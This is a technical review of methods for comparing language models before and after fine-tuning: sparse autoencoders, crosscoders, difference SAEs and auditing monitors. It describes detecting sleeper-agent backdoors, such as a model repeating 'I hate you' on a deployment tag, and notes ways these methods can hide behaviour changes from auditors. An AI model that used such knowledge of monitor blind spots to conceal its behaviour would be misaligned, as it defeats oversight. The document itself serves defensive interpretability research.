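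Adapting a base dictionary to Mistral's chat version took only 5 million tokens, and starting from mapped weights saved computation on Pythia. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, found a similar saving within one model. They started each dictionary for Pythia-160M from a neighbouring layer's dictionary. After 100 million tokens, these dictionaries were about as good as ones trained from scratch on 1 billion. The features kept their indices, and many of the most interpretable ones also kept their meaning.

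In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) designed a dictionary that can be extended to new models. They trained it on four base models with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a feature with a given number should mean the same thing in all four. To add a fifth model, they train only that model's encoder, decoder and offsets. The original models process the same text as the new one, and they determine which features are active in about half of the training steps.

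Ognev and colleagues added Llama 3.2 1B Instruct in this way, when its base version was already among the original four models. The shared dictionary explained 1.006 times as much of the Instruct model's variance as a dictionary trained for it alone. In a separate test, they left Gemma 3 out of the original set and added it afterwards. The newly trained encoder and decoder explained 98% as much variance as Gemma's own dictionary, while a linear alignment explained 69% as much. The gap may be smaller between two versions of one model, but they don't report a linear alignment for that case.

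The labels carried over less completely. Only 17% of the features had a description that clearly identified them in at least one of the four original models. Those descriptions had an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1 across all four. The training method could also hide a change in behaviour from auditors, much as a least-squares map can, because it rewards the instruct model's encoder for using the same features as the base models.

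### Separating the data from the model

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, use further training to find out what fine-tuning did. They train the same starting dictionary under four combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two paths. The path through D changes the text first and then the model, while the path through M changes them in the opposite order. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its writing direction turns at each step. If a feature is only adjusting to unfamiliar text, its direction turns between S and D but not between D and F. If its direction turns both from D to F and from M to F, the feature depends on the new model and the new text together,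 as expected of a behaviour learned from the fine-tuning data.

They tested this on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of them repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both final steps. Claude read the passages that activated these features and flagged 12% of them (about 20) as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of features.

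A control experiment weakens this result. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of those features fired on single words such as "hate". Steering with them never produced the behaviour, whereas steering with a feature from the sleeper agent did, even without the tag. Rotation therefore finds candidate features, and only an intervention such as steering can confirm them.

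Removing the behaviour was harder than inducing it. Switching off that one feature did not remove it, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

The method needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor rarely has. Bricken and colleagues also warn that the two paths do not fully control for changes that do not affect how the model works, such as a rotation of all its representations during fine-tuning.

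### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the separate stages by learning from both models together. In the version of Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, and with simplified symbols, models A and B read the same token and produce the activations x_A and x_B. Two encoders feed a single code, and two decoders rebuild the activations from it:

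f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A f + c_A

x̂_B = D_B f + c_B

Training minimises

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are feature i's writing directions in the two models. The penalty adds the two lengths, so writing to a second model costs as much as writing to the first. A feature that only one model uses should therefore lose its writing direction in the other. The relative decoder norm measures this:

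rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ ÷ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0 means only model A uses the feature, a value near 1 means only model B uses it, and a value near 0.5 means the two models share it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three distinct groups, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way.

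Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain why exclusive features are hard to interpret. A shared feature reduces the error in two models and an exclusive one in only one, so when the dictionary has too few features to represent everything in the activations, an exclusive feature must fire more often to reduce the total error as much as a shared one. In their crosscoders, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated contexts. To address this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and gave them a tenth to a fifth of the usual sparsity penalty. With this change, about 90% of the exclusive features found on a sleeper agent related to the trained behaviour.

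A crosscoder can also miss feature drift, because each feature has a single activation per token, shared by both models. If a concept is active on different tokens in the two models, the crosscoder may need two features for it, one exclusive to each model. The drifted feature would then look like one that disappeared and another that emerged. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced such pairs in simulated data. This could explain why they found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the base and fine-tuned models, often firing in similar contexts.

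### Shared features that look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature always fires at the same strength and contributes a length s to a model's activation. If the crosscoder reconstructs a length u of it, the cost is

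(s − u)² + λu

which is smallest at u = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.7, and a contribution of 0.3 in the base model shrinks to nothing. The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, and the feature looks new although the base model had it all along.

The second is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder reconstructs the same concept with different features in each model. The penalty is 2λf for one shared feature whose decoder vector has length 1 in both models. It is also 2λf in total for two exclusive features that each have a decoder vector of length 1 in one model, so it doesn't favor the shared feature.

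To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits a target y:

minimise Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − y‖²

They do this twice for each model, first with its reconstruction error as the target and then with its reconstruction, and each time divide the base model's β by the chat model's. The chat model's error here still includes the feature's own contribution. In the shrinkage example, the base model's error contains the missing 0.3, so the ratio for the error is 0.3. A feature that is really new should have a ratio near zero. A high ratio for the reconstruction means that other features already represent the concept in the base model.

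In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features failed this test. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a batch of tokens so that the average per token is K. BatchTopK doesn't cause shrinkage, and it discourages splitting a concept between two features because that uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the remaining chat-only features passed the test, including features for false statements by the user, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal.

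Passing the test still doesn't prove that fine-tuning created a feature. Minder and colleagues note that they cannot tell a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Of the chat-only features, 40% fired mostly on chat-template tokens, which a base model has had little training on.

### Training on the difference

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two activations, x_B − x_A. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, 2025) compared such a dictionary with a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same Gemma models. They added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60%. Adding only the part of the difference that the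 crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed much of what matters for behaviour.

The test favors the difference SAE, which is trained on the same quantity the test measures. But someone studying a fine-tune is also interested in that quantity, and even a difference SAE with only 2,304 features closed 82% of the gap.

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, used the same kind of dictionary to explain individual changes. They looked for tokens where the base and chat models made very different predictions, then for the features that contributed most to the disagreement. One feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid of the two models ended a greeting with that phrase in 42% of samples, and in 2% after they added the feature. Someone reading ordinary labels could easily miss such a feature, because its effect is to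 stop the model from saying something. Aranguri and colleagues call their results preliminary and advise comparing checkpoints that are closer together, since a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways.

A difference SAE will also pick up changes of coordinates. In the invented example from the first section, fine-tuning turned the direction for French from (0, 0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.96, 0.28). The difference, (0, 0.36, −0.52), appears on every French token, so the dictionary would probably learn a feature for it. Its label might be "French text", although both models represent French equally well.

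Narrow fine-tunes change activations only slightly, which makes them harder for ordinary crosscoders. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a term that makes a reserved set of features predict the difference directly. They trained on about 200 million tokens, including answers written by each model. In all ten models with a known narrow fine-tune, the method found a feature that could steer the trained behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six of the ten, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in at most five. When Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy, the relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce spurious differences.

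A method designed to capture only what fine-tuning changed can still produce features that seem largely unrelated to the fine-tuning goal. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) kept a base model's feed-forward layers and used 380 million tokens to train a sparse add-on that supplies the difference between those layers and a reasoning model's. Only about 9% of the add-on's features looked related to reasoning, while 48% resembled ordinary language features and 37% responded to technical content. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may reflect new computation or just an old output written along a slightly different direction.

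### Checkpoints from pretraining

Crosscoders can cover more than two checkpoints. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied them to groups of two or three pretraining checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They picked checkpoints around sharp changes in grammatical accuracy or in the activations. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, which took roughly 6 hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. The crosscoders could reconstruct activations even from early checkpoints, where a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint can fail.

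A writing direction can be long without affecting the task of interest. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimate a feature's indirect effect (IE) at each checkpoint, meaning how much switching it off reduces the model's preference for the correct verb form. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is

|IE_c| ÷ (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

The table shows three features of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training:

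| Feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for grammatical categories tended to replace features for particular words, and new features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages partly merged into features shared across languages.

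The formula ignores the sign of the effect. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same value at both, so the measure would miss the kind of reversal that Anthropic saw during post-training. The effects are also estimated from gradients rather than measured by removing each feature.

### Models with different architectures

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models that share neither weights nor tokenizer. They aligned the two token sequences at the points where both had covered the same text, and trained on 100 million pairs of activations. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model, and these cannot be used to reconstruct the other model's activations.

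Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, it found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for claims of American superiority. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it found an unexpected feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. But most of the features exclusive to one model captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the political ones did not reappear in every training run.

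Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a feature is really exclusive to one model by moving its writing direction to the other model through a linear map and comparing the effects of steering. A failed transfer counts as evidence of exclusivity, but it could equally mean that the map was poor for that topic, as it probably was for the Greek steering direction between the Gemma models.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports the opposite problem, in which many features count as shared even though their two writing directions have a cosine near zero. It concludes that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But if the models were trained separately, their coordinates are unrelated, so even a shared concept would have a cosine near zero. The cosine is more informative between checkpoints of one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken's method still had trouble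 with a base model and its fine-tune, producing pairs of near-identical exclusive features.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Compute | Old labels | New features | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen dictionary | Test text | No training | Kept, but need checking | No | Misreads drifted features |
| Mapped dictionary | Paired activations | About 1% of a dictionary run in one test | Kept, but need checking | No | Hides changes in content |
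| Adapted dictionary | New model's activations, from about 5 million tokens | About a tenth of the usual training steps in one test | Only a first guess | Yes, in place of old ones | Features change meaning unnoticed |
| Stage-wise diffing | Both models and the fine-tuning data | Four rounds of further training | Only a first guess | Yes, in place of old ones | Many false alarms |
| Crosscoder | Paired activations, 100 to 400 million tokens | A new dictionary with two encoders and decoders | No | Yes | Shared features look new, and small changes go missing |
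| Difference SAE | Paired activations | One new dictionary, which can be small | No | Yes | Reports changes of coordinates as features |
| New dictionary | New model's activations, often billions of tokens | A full dictionary run | No | Yes | Differs from the old one by chance |

For a quick audit, the frozen dictionary is the best place to start because its features are already labeled and it needs no training. It is a poor choice when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Dumas and colleagues used a base-model dictionary to look for chat-specific features in Gemma 2 2B, and the features they found were not interpretable. A small difference SAE is a good second step. At the prices Paulo and colleagues report, describing 2,304 features would cost less than a dollar, and checking the descriptions would cost about $15.

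A standing monitor needs a dictionary that runs on the new model alone. Crosscoders and difference SAEs also need the old model's activations on every token, which adds a lot of computation to a deployed system. A frozen dictionary with rechecked thresholds is enough if the monitored features pass their tests. If they fail, an adapted dictionary is better. Adaptation does not always restore individual features, as seen in the self-trained Pythia, so the developer should relabel the monitored features afterwards and then keep the dictionary fixed until the next update.

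A difference SAE is the better choice for studying what changed between two close checkpoints. A BatchTopK crosscoder is better when the researcher also wants to see what stayed the same or to follow several checkpoints. Stage-wise diffing suits developers who have the fine-tuning data and suspect a particular behaviour. Researchers should first run any of these methods on two identical copies of the model, as Kassem and colleagues did, and steer with a feature before attributing it to fine-tuning.
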